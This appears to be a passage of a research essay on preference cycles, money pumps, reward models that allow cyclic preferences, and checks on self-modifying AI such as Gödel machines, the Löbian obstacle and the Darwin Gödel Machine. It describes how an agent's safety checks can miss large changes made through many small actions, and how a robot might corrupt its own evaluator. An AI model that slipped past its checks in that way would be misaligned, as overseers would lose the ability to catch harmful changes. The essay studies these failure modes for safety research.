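2. The professor swaps C for B, which has more prestige for slightly less money, and has spent $40.
3. The professor swaps B for A for the same reason, and has spent $60.

The professor is back where they started but $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

An exploiter could charge the delivery robot up to 4 parcels' worth of fees for one trip around its first cycle, because the robot thought that Route C beat A by 2 parcels, B beat C by 1 and A beat B by 1. This total equals the sum of the robot's errors. Only the swap from A to C was a mistake. It reduced deliveries from 10 parcels to 8, and the other two swaps raised them to 9 and then back to 10. If the robot had given each route a single score, its errors would have cancelled around the loop, and nobody could have charged it anything for the full circuit.

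### What the loss requires

The professor loses money only because several conditions hold together. Someone offers the trades in the right order and keeps offering them. The professor's preferences stay the same, and each fee is smaller than the value the professor places on the swap. The professor also decides on each offer without considering past or future trades.

Cyclic preferences can slow the robot down even when no rival is offering it trades. Suppose that at every junction it compares its current route with one of the other two, chosen at random. It always prefers exactly one of the other two to its current route, so it will switch at about half of the junctions for as long as it drives. A robot with transitive preferences would stop switching once it reached its favourite route. If each switch takes time, the cyclic robot delivers fewer parcels. A rival would make things worse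 by always offering the route that the robot prefers to its current one.

Looking ahead protects an agent from the simplest scheme. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) analyse a version in which only the last of the three trades has a fee. The agent knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards. It predicts that it would accept the third trade, paying to swap B for A. Accepting the second trade, of C for B, would therefore leave it with A minus the fee, which it likes less than C. So it trades A for C and then stops, without paying anything.

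The same foresight fails against what Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A and hears three offers, and accepting any of them ends the deal:

1. It can pay a small fee to keep A.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. If it refused the second offer, it would therefore end up with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer too. If it refused the first offer, it would then end up with B. It prefers keeping A and paying the fee to having B, so it accepts the first offer and pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three. If small price differences never change its preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay more than $1 million.

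An earlier scheme also worked against agents with foresight, but the exploiter had to repeat any offer that the agent refused. The scheme also assumed that agents would keep trusting their own future rationality after making an irrational choice. The Upfront Money Pump does not need this assumption about trust. *Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) questioned whether being exploitable necessarily proves that an agent is irrational. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the assumptions behind such schemes, and memory does partly protect agents against them.

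### Will capable agents shed their cycles?

Some AI theorists expect avoidable losses to push capable agents towards consistency. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets out a version of this argument inspired by Stephen Omohundro and by Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In this version, an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can be led into a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, keep the systems that perform best, and use AI to improve them further. Since exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this process should remove them.

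In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects to the first step. The standard theorem about the expected utility axioms does not mention exploitation, so linking the axioms to guaranteed losses requires separate arguments with their own assumptions. Bales accepts that such arguments exist for transitivity but finds none for continuity, the axiom that Camara's greedy algorithm violates.

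AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose main author is Katja Grace, defends a weaker claim. Possible losses give agents some incentive to become more consistent, but the incentive changes an agent only under conditions like these:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
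- The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become consistent.
- The agent can change its own preferences.

Just finding cycles could take a lot of work. One hundred options contain 161,700 triples, and an agent that judges pairs only as they arise has no list of its preferences to check. AI Impacts adds that the pressure to become consistent may often be too weak to matter. But inconsistency can waste effort even when nobody exploits it, as when a company rotates between three chief executives who keep reversing one another's policies.

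Bales argues that the drawbacks of becoming completely unexploitable probably outweigh the benefits. A hypothetical money pump does no harm. A real exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the relevant goods. Someone who meets these conditions may have easier methods, such as fraud or using better knowledge of the stock market, which work just as well on an agent with consistent preferences.

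Avoiding cycles requires extra computation and takes work that developers could have spent on other abilities, such as financial reasoning. Camara showed that satisfying the expected utility axioms can also lower an agent's payoff. Bales points out that many companies survive in highly competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles.

Bales's third cost arises when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor's preferences consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. Because the first AI prefers C to A, it considers this swap a change for the worse and finds the successor less useful for being consistent.

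*Agency and Coherence* replies to the claim that exploiters will be rare. In a world without other agents, an inconsistent agent falls into traps only when they happen to arise. Once there are many consistent agents, they will look for inconsistent ones to exploit for resources. The pressure to be consistent therefore grows as more agents become consistent. The post adds that machine learning models are usually trained without other agents, so they face less of this pressure. So a model could enter a competitive market without having had much reason to lose its cyclic preferences.

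Bales accepts that advanced AI may come closer to being unexploitable, especially in common situations and where the risk of exploitation is serious. It is reasonable to expect this of the purchasing program, because suppliers can test its threshold with a few offers. A cycle among prices it handles every day will probably be found and fixed, but one among goods it rarely buys could last indefinitely.

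Grace raises a deeper problem with the third condition on the list, which is that an agent might not see its loss as a reason to change. The professor lost $60 through three exchanges, each of which the professor considered an improvement. Instead of concluding that one of the exchanges was a mistake, the professor could conclude that the loss was worthwhile. Pointing out that the professor also prefers having contract A and $60 to having contract A alone doesn't resolve this, because that preference only adds to the conflict and doesn't determine which of the others to give up. In an essay about why people should try to make their values systematic, the philosopher Carlsmith is also dissatisfied with the answer that doing so protects them from money pumps.

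With a global utility function, the robot has a much better reply, because it has a reason to correct its preference for C over A and keep the other two. It would also have no objection to a successor that preferred A to C. Grace's argument and Bales's third cost are therefore strongest against agents that have no standard beyond their pairwise preferences, which may include today's language models. AI Impacts notes that an agent's creators could supply the pressure instead, although they would mainly want its preferences to match their own.

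*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether designers should aim for global consistency. It argues that rationality does not require it, and suggests building tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent locally but fit no single utility function. Local consistency may be enough for a tool with a narrow task, but it gives little protection to an agent that trades across many contexts, because a single preference cycle is enough for someone to exploit it.

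### Repairs for everyday decisions

The simplest way to prevent cycles is to score each option once and use that score in every comparison. For *n* options, this takes *n* evaluations instead of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 needed to compare every pair. However, the agent has to put every attribute on a common scale, which the threshold rule avoided. Scoring routes separately can also be less accurate than comparing them directly, because separate forecasts may contain different errors for the streets two routes share, while a direct comparison ignores those streets. A robot can avoid this loss by storing one forecast per street and adding up the forecasts for each route, so that errors on shared streets cancel. These methods don't correct bad forecasts, so an error about one bridge will add the same error to the score of every route that crosses it.

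Giving every option the same prediction budget removes the cycles caused by uneven search, but it wastes computation on easy choices or leaves hard ones with too little. Suppose a deep search of one of the three plans in the earlier example takes 10 units of computation and a shallow search takes 1. Searching all three deeply takes 30 units. Searching all three shallowly, then searching A and C deeply and storing the latest value of each plan, takes only 23. The stored values are 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. This order happens to be correct, but the program has undervalued B, which a deep search would score at 8. With different numbers, mixing depths could put B in the wrong place. Even with equal budgets, the program can't predict anything beyond the depth of its search.

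If different descriptions cause the cycle, the agent can convert each option to a standard form before evaluating it. The delivery robot could turn every map into a list of addresses. Each conversion takes time and may discard useful information, such as a shortcut that is obvious on the map. Alternatively, the robot could evaluate both descriptions and average the values. It would then value job B at 6, the same as job A and less than job C, but it would have to do an extra evaluation. Both methods work only when the robot recognises that two descriptions match, which no efficient program can always do if P ≠ NP. Bales also mentions describing the world coarsely enough to make maximising expected utility tractable, but the agent then can't respond to the details it has left out.

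#### Remembering past choices

An agent can also limit its losses without correcting its preferences. Suppose the professor follows the rule "never pay for something I have already given up". They make the first two swaps but refuse to buy back contract A, so they lose only $40 but are left with contract B, which they like less than A. In a cycle of *n* options, the rule limits the loss to *n* − 1 fees. It doesn't prevent the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays to keep A before giving anything up.

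An agent could also make a plan, such as refusing all offers, and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent can't be exploited but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness. Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and finds all of them implausible as replies to the money-pump argument. In one version, the agent follows its plan while preferring not to, which Gustafsson considers irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, which prevents the loss, but the agent then concedes that its original preferences were at fault.

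A designer can accept that concession, because the aim is to protect the agent, not to defend its cycle. But in practice, a rule against going back can block sensible changes of mind, such as returning to Route A when a closed bridge reopens. The agent must also recognise an option it has given up even when someone describes it differently. Two identical robots with different histories will make different choices from the same options. And because the agent can't tell from its memory of past choices which comparison was wrong, it may settle on a poor option and stay there.

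#### Fitting one ranking to conflicting comparisons

When an agent already has a set of pairwise judgements, it can look for the ranking that fits them best. One method is to find the ranking that overrules the fewest judgements. This is NP-hard in general, and even ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings. For the robot's three routes, overruling any one of the three judgements removes the cycle, so three rankings fit equally well and the method doesn't determine which to use.

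Another method uses the size of each estimated lead. It gives each route a score, chosen so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the robot's three leads, measured by the sum of squared errors. The scores are −1/3 for A, 0 for B and 1/3 for C, so the robot would now rank the routes C, B, A, the reverse of the correct order. This ranking is consistent, but it follows the robot's largest estimate, which was the wrong one. A fitted ranking works well when errors are small and independent, because such errors tend to cancel out. When an error is systematic, the robot would do better to use its computation to check one of the judgements in the loop.

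### Reward models and cyclic preferences

Many AI developers fit scores to conflicting comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which Chawla and colleagues also used for each ordering in their mixture model:

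P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(*y*) − r(*z*)]),

where r(*y*) is the score of answer *y*. An answer with a higher score than another must win more than half the time, so the formula cannot represent a majority cycle.

Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Every answer wins and loses equally often overall, so the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison. This removes the cycle by discarding the preferences in all three comparisons. That is the right result if the cycle came from random mistakes by people judging equally good answers, but it loses information if the cycle reflects real differences in what people value.

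Such cycles can have several causes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says they arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as in the professor's choices. It also cites a proof that identifying the different types of people behind a mixed set of judgements requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a single reward can't always summarise the preferences of people who disagree.

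In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that, with at least three people, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 answers, it is at least 99.7%. The theorem of Liu and colleagues also covers rankings that are not equally likely, but it assumes that rankings come from a particular random model. It also counts a single cycle anywhere as a failure, although a reward model could miss a cycle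 among three mediocre answers and still identify the best one.

#### Models that can represent cycles

A model can learn cyclic preferences by taking two answers together and predicting which one people will prefer. But it must then evaluate each pair separately, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) adds that its predictions can depend on which answer comes first. The paper proposes a General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. This model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

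With two numbers per answer, we can picture each answer as a point on a circle. The strength of the preference for one answer over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The model converts this strength into a probability with the same formula as before. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with a strength of 0.87, so it wins about 70% of the time. The model needs only one evaluation per answer, as Bradley-Terry does, because the comparison is simple arithmetic.

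The circle has no room for a fourth answer that beats all three. A point can beat only the points in the half of the circle ahead of it, and A, B and C are spread all the way around. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proved that more numbers per answer make this possible in some cases. But for any fixed quantity of numbers, there is a cycle that leaves no room for an answer that beats every member. They therefore combined the two approaches:

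strength = [r(*y*) − r(*z*)] + cyclic part.

We can split the robot's estimated leads in the same way. The fitted scores give leads of −1/3 for A over B, −1/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A. Adding a cyclic part of 4/3 to each gives the original leads of 1, 1 and 2. In the combined model, an answer with a high enough score beats every member of a cycle, however complicated the cycle is.

In tests on artificial data with one dominant answer and a cycle among three others, the combined model found the dominant answer faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model on the same set of preferences and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mainly measures how often a model picks the best of four answers. The table gives the average score for the best version of each kind.

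| Underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The combined model beat the better alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama, but it did not lead in every subject. On mathematics, the best Llama version scored 60.11%, compared with 64.48% for Bradley-Terry. Mathematical questions have correct answers, so a cyclic part may have little to learn from them. The benchmark doesn't measure how many cycles a model reproduces, so the gains could partly reflect the combined model's greater flexibility. Huang and colleagues found that the cyclic part may also have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

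The gains were larger when they used the preference models to train a language model. Their training method relies mostly on the scores at first and gradually gives more weight to the cyclic part. With preferences from the Gemma-based models, the resulting language model won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for the General Preference Model. Those two used an older training method, so the improvement can't all be credited to the cyclic part. GPT models judged the comparisons, although the researchers also checked them against human judgements.

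A developer who keeps a cycle in the preference model still needs a way to choose an answer. Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice as a game between two language models, won by the model whose answer people prefer. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The best strategy is then to give each answer a third of the time, because none of the three can beat that mix more than half the time.

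Liu and colleagues proved that Nash learning settles on a single answer only if that answer would beat each of the others in a majority vote. Such winners become rare as the number of answers, *n*, grows. With three people, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many answers make a winner about half as likely. A language model trained to maximise a reward without any restraint tends to give one answer every time. Nash learning is more likely to preserve variety, which matters when people disagree on matters of opinion.

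Spreading choices across the options in a cycle is much less useful when the cycle comes from a miscalculation. If the delivery robot chose each of its three routes a third of the time, it would deliver 9 parcels on average instead of the 10 it could deliver by always taking Route A. Designers therefore need to know why a cycle exists before deciding whether to preserve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend learning a single reward only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Counting parcels is such a task, but judging which of three jokes is funniest may not be.

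## Global evaluation before self-modification

An agent that can rewrite its own program can go around a preference cycle without an exploiter, because it can propose each change itself. Suppose the delivery robot has three versions of its route planner, and prefers C to A, B to C and A to B. It replaces A with C, C with B and B with A, and then starts again. If each rewrite takes ten minutes, the robot loses half an hour per cycle.

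Self-modification can also produce a loop when no version has cyclic preferences. Unlike an ordinary choice of route, a rewrite changes which program makes the next choice, and the new version may rank the versions differently.

| Version in charge | Its ranking, best first | Switches to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A, C | B |
| B | C, B, A | C |
| C | A, C, B | A |

Each version of the robot has a transitive ranking, but the robot still cycles through the versions. To prevent this, all the versions need to use the same standard.

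Mistakes in self-modification can also be harder to undo. A bad route delays a few parcels, and the robot can choose a better one next time. But suppose the robot rewrites its evaluator and accidentally makes the evaluator count parcels loaded instead of parcels delivered by noon. From then on, the robot will judge every rewrite by parcels loaded, including any rewrite that would correct the mistake.

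Some designers therefore want an agent to carry out a global evaluation before it modifies itself. The agent would check the full predicted effect of the change on the utility function, instead of checking the change only against local rules or subgoals.

### Layered checks in *Creating Friendly AI*

A global evaluation of every possible plan would take too much computation. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky proposes looking less far ahead when inventing a plan than when verifying it. The system uses local heuristics to suggest and refine plans, then runs a global check on the finished plan just before acting. Suppose a local check takes 1 unit of computation, a global check takes 1,000, and the system considers 500 plans. Checking every plan locally and only the chosen one globally would take 1,500 units, compared with 500,000 for checking them all globally.

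Yudkowsky lists four layers of checks:

- checks while the system is inventing a plan
- checks on the finished plan
- checks for whether an action could have large, irreversible consequences, and so needs a long predictive horizon
- checks for whether the consequences would be bad

The third layer relies on cues that take little computation to detect. Dropping a refrigerator out of a third-story window needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke, and a system can recognise this from the refrigerator's weight before it works out who might be standing below. For actions inside a computer, the cue might be how much memory would change. If the cue fails, the system won't do enough computation to apply its knowledge of gravity and human bodies. Yudkowsky warned that an AI without specialised hardware for perception could be far worse than people at recognising dangerous actions.

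The final check can also catch outdated subgoals, because it traces the plan back to the supergoals. Yudkowsky expected the check to add very little overhead on fast hardware if the system ran it only before major actions.

Changes to the goal system get a long horizon whatever the cues suggest. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53, and then asks at 7:13. The AI might answer "Six-thirteen" out of habit. Yudkowsky considers most such errors non-malicious mistakes that the AI itself would want to prevent. But a habit that affected decisions about the goal system could be catastrophic, so those decisions "should always have huge computational horizons", and the system should always verify them consciously.

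Yudkowsky calls the layered method an interim solution and says it is not foolproof. If the system overlooks a problem while forming a plan, a later check can reject the plan but can't supply the better one that the system might have found by considering the problem from the start.

The check can also miss a large change made through many small actions. A system that makes thousands of decisions per second can't look far ahead in each one. It might never decide to erase its memory, yet make a million decisions that each clear 64 kilobytes, or about 64 gigabytes in total, with none large enough to trigger a closer look. Yudkowsky calls this autonomic blindness. He suggests that the system could sample its small decisions at random and look for unexpected patterns, pass all real-world actions through a single queue for inspection, or use a huge horizon for every decision. The last two could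 slow the system down or use a lot of computation. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI capable of harming people to have this problem, but he acknowledged that this was not the conservative assumption.

Small rewrites can add up in the same way. Suppose the robot's check ignores any predicted loss of less than 0.1 parcels. A thousand rewrites with a loss of 0.01 parcels each would all pass, for a total loss of 10 parcels. The robot could detect this by occasionally comparing its current version with the original as well as with the previous one.

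### What a check can guarantee

A check for bad consequences does not rule out loops, because every rewrite in a loop may be harmless by itself. To rule them out, the agent must compare each new version with the current one on a fixed score. Let s(v) be the score of version v, and suppose the agent accepts a new version only if

s(new) ≥ s(current) + m,

where m is a positive minimum gain. The score rises with every change, so the agent can never return to an earlier version. After k changes, the score is at least km higher than the starting score s₀. If no version can score more than S, then

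k ≤ (S − s₀) / m.

For example, if a robot delivers 8 of its 20 parcels by noon and requires a gain of at least 0.5 parcels from each rewrite, it can rewrite itself at most 24 times.

This bound requires the minimum gain. If any improvement were enough, the score could rise from 8 to 8.5, 8.75, 8.875 and so on forever, given infinitely many possible versions. If the agent also accepted equal scores, it could switch back and forth between two equally good versions.

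A bounded agent usually has to estimate the scores. Suppose every estimate is within d of the true score. In the worst case, the agent overrates the new version by d and underrates the current one by d, so

true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2d.

An estimated gain of more than 2d therefore guarantees a real improvement. If the agent requires an estimated gain of at least 2d + m, each change raises the true score by at least m, and the bound on the number of changes still holds.

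An estimated gain of exactly 2d is not enough. Suppose three versions all deliver 10 parcels and d is 1. In each comparison, the robot might estimate 11 for the new version and 9 for the current one. Every rewrite would seem to gain 2 parcels, so the robot could keep cycling through the three versions forever.

The stricter rule also rejects some good changes. The agent might underestimate a gain by as much as 2d, so a change is guaranteed to be accepted only if its true gain is at least 4d + m. With d = 1 and m = 0.5, the robot could reject a version that would deliver 4 more parcels. More accurate forecasts would reduce this problem, but they take more computation.

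The agent can avoid loops by storing one context-free score for each version and switching only to versions with a higher stored score. But it may still end up with a worse version. If it stored 9.2 for a version that actually delivers 10 parcels and 9.4 for one that delivers 8.5, it would switch from the first to the second. The margin of 2d prevents such losses.

### When the standard changes

These guarantees assume that the agent measures every version the same way. The table shows how a robot that requires an estimated gain of at least 1 can still return to version A. The first loop uses the values from the earlier example of shallow and deep searches. In the second, the robot values version B at 4 when it reads B's source code and at 8 when it reads a summary. In the third, it tests the versions on a different day's deliveries each time.

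| What changes | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction budget | A to B: 5 to 6 (shallow) | B to C: 6 to 7 (shallow) | C to A: 4 to 9 (deep) |
| Description | A to C: 6 to 7 | C to B: 7 to 8 (summary) | B to A: 4 to 6 (source code) |
| Score | A to B: 5 to 6 (Monday) | B to C: 5 to 6 (Tuesday) | C to A: 5 to 6 (Wednesday) |

A large enough margin would prevent the first two loops. If the deep values are correct, the shallow search is wrong by up to 4, so the robot should require an estimated gain of more than 8. It would then reject all three rewrites. But a designer who measured errors only in deep searches would set the margin much too low. The margin must allow for the worst budget and the most misleading description that the agent might use.

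No margin for error can fix the third case, because the three tests measure different things. If the designer cares about average performance over the week, the robot should test every version on the same mixture of days. If the roads have permanently changed, the robot should rescore its current version under the new conditions before comparing it with other versions, and going back to an earlier version may be the right choice. The guarantee against loops applies only between such changes.

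### Gödel machines

An agent that could prove its rewrites beneficial would not need a margin for error. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine of this kind. Its initial software contains a problem solver, which interacts with the world, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. In the standard version, utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, allowing for the resources that computation uses.

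The machine rewrites itself in three steps:

1. The proof searcher runs programs that each propose a replacement for the current software and try to write a proof about it.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to the replacement at a particular time, t₁, would give higher utility than continuing with the current software.
3. If it finds one with enough time left before t₁, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

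The proof must therefore establish that

u(switch at t₁) > u(don't switch at t₁).

The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

Under Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes is better than waiting for its proof searcher to find another. This holds because the machine compares switching with not switching, which includes everything it would do if it kept searching. Suppose one rewrite would gain 2 parcels a day but use up all the robot's spare memory, while another hour of searching would find one that gains 5. A robot that accepted any sufficient gain would take the first, but a Gödel machine with correct axioms would keep searching because it couldn't prove that switching was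 better.

The proof also covers any later rewrites that would follow from the first. A Gödel machine therefore evaluates the first step of a loop by where the whole loop leads, unlike the robot, which evaluated each step separately. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite it can prove won't make things worse. Such a machine could in principle alternate between two equally good programs if switching used no time or other resources.

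The rewrite is "globally optimal" only in the sense that it is the best choice given the axioms, the available resources and the original method of searching for proofs. A much better program may exist. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some improvements even if it has unlimited computation. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any rewrite was useful.

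Consistent axioms can also be false. If one of the robot's axioms is that a closed bridge is open, the robot may validly prove that a rewrite will help, make the rewrite, and then deliver fewer parcels.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

If a rewrite makes an agent more intelligent, the agent can't check it by predicting everything the new version will do. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov but had good reason to believe it would try to win, because they understood how it searched for moves. An agent has to judge a more intelligent successor by similarly abstract reasoning. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. They doubted that real agents would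 rely entirely on formal proofs but considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component called the suggester can propose another action, but it must supply a proof that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is missing or invalid. If the agent's axioms are true, the action it takes never has lower expected utility than the default.

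Now suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same design. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will either take its default action or act on a proof that another action is at least as good.
2. If it has such a proof, the action really is at least as good.
3. Either way, the successor will do at least as well as its default.

The second step assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules of proof, the agent would have to prove that its own system is reliable. For example, it would have to prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to proving that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

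Löb's theorem (1955) extends this result. If a system can prove the statement "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can also prove X. An agent whose system could prove that statement for every X could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite was an improvement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A consistent agent may be unable to approve a successor that reasons the same way, even when the rewrite is obviously safe.

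Adding an axiom of self-trust creates another problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its future self will either press it or have a proof that someone will press it later. Since it trusts its future self, it does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so each delay passes its check and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. They report that a system based on probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same problem.

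Researchers have found several partial solutions. One is to use a series of proof systems, each with an extra axiom that the system below it is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh system can approve a successor that uses the sixth, and so on, but after seven rewrites it has no weaker system left. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising series that never runs out, in which each system treats the next one as reliable only for certain claims. These include claims that a condition a computer can check will hold at every future time, which would cover "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t", for every t.

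*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the successor should only prove theorems and leave all actions to the original agent. This avoids the harder problem of trusting the successor to act, but it also prevents the agent from handing over control. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's obstacle, and presents two logics that avoid it.

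Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that another machine with the same proof system is consistent. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing. If its own proof system were inconsistent, it might later, by luck, "prove" and adopt the best possible policy, so it can't rule out that continuing would be just as good. This suggests that the machine may rarely find the proof it needs to rewrite itself. The argument is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which applies only once the machine has found that proof.

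### Replacing proof with tests

Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle, because an agent can measure how well a successor performs without proving that its reasoning is sound. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. A new tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), starts with one coding agent, a program built around a language model that does not change. It then repeats four steps:

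1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the DGM adds it to the archive.

The new agent doesn't need to score higher than its parent. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

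A rule that every change must improve the score might have prevented some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so the rule would have rejected them. A version of the system that always built on its latest working agent did worse than the one with an archive.

The DGM can accept worse agents because it keeps the better ones. A loop would waste computation, but the DGM could still return to any earlier agent. A designer could therefore let copies explore freely in an archive and require a reliable gain only before deploying one.

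The scores are uncertain. The DGM first tests each agent on a few tasks, then tests only the promising ones on more. An agent that can solve 40% of all tasks would typically score about 6 percentage points above or below that on a random sample of 60. The highest score in a large archive is therefore probably partly due to luck.

The DGM also doesn't compare entire futures, as the Gödel machine does. It assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between agents' scores and their potential for further improvement. Their system rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.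 A real system can only estimate this value, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the method as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal.

In the original DGM, a fixed procedure written by the researchers tells each agent how to look for improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure part of the code that the agent can rewrite. They ran each experiment five times and report the median scores on tasks not used to select agents:

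| Task | Initial agent | DGM adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which research papers a conference accepted | 0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 6.0% | 34.8% | 37.2% |

The initial score of zero on research papers is misleading, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The differences between hyperagents and the adapted DGM were not statistically significant, but hyperagents reached their scores without researchers redesigning the improvement procedure for each task. On Polyglot, they improved by about as much as the original DGM.

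### Limiting the risk of false improvements

By requiring enough evidence from tests before it accepts a change, an agent can guarantee a limit on its chance of ever accepting one that is not an improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for this in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Before each test, the agent sets the probability of wrongly accepting a useless or harmful change. These probabilities shrink with each attempt so that their total never exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, one schedule allows 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third.

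If the tests are valid and the score stays fixed, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change raises the score, in which case the agent never returns to an earlier version. This is a statistical form of the fixed-score argument that allows a small risk of failure instead of requiring a strict limit on the size of errors.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted its own settings for a numerical calculation. In 76.5% of runs that relied on a quick test of eight tasks, the program accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the stricter rule, it accepted no such changes. The stricter rule raised the average final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the program needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. In a second version of the experiment, the quick test made no mistakes, so the extra evaluations brought no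 benefit.

Small gains take the most comparisons to confirm. According to a formula in the same paper, about 2,400 comparisons are enough to give one simple test a 90% chance of accepting a gain of 10 percentage points on the first attempt. For a gain of 5 points, about 9,500 are enough. Later attempts require stronger evidence, so they need even more comparisons.

Wu and colleagues also applied the rule to an image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.7 points in development and 11.9 points in the confirmation test, so the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.4 points in development but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the system kept its current version.

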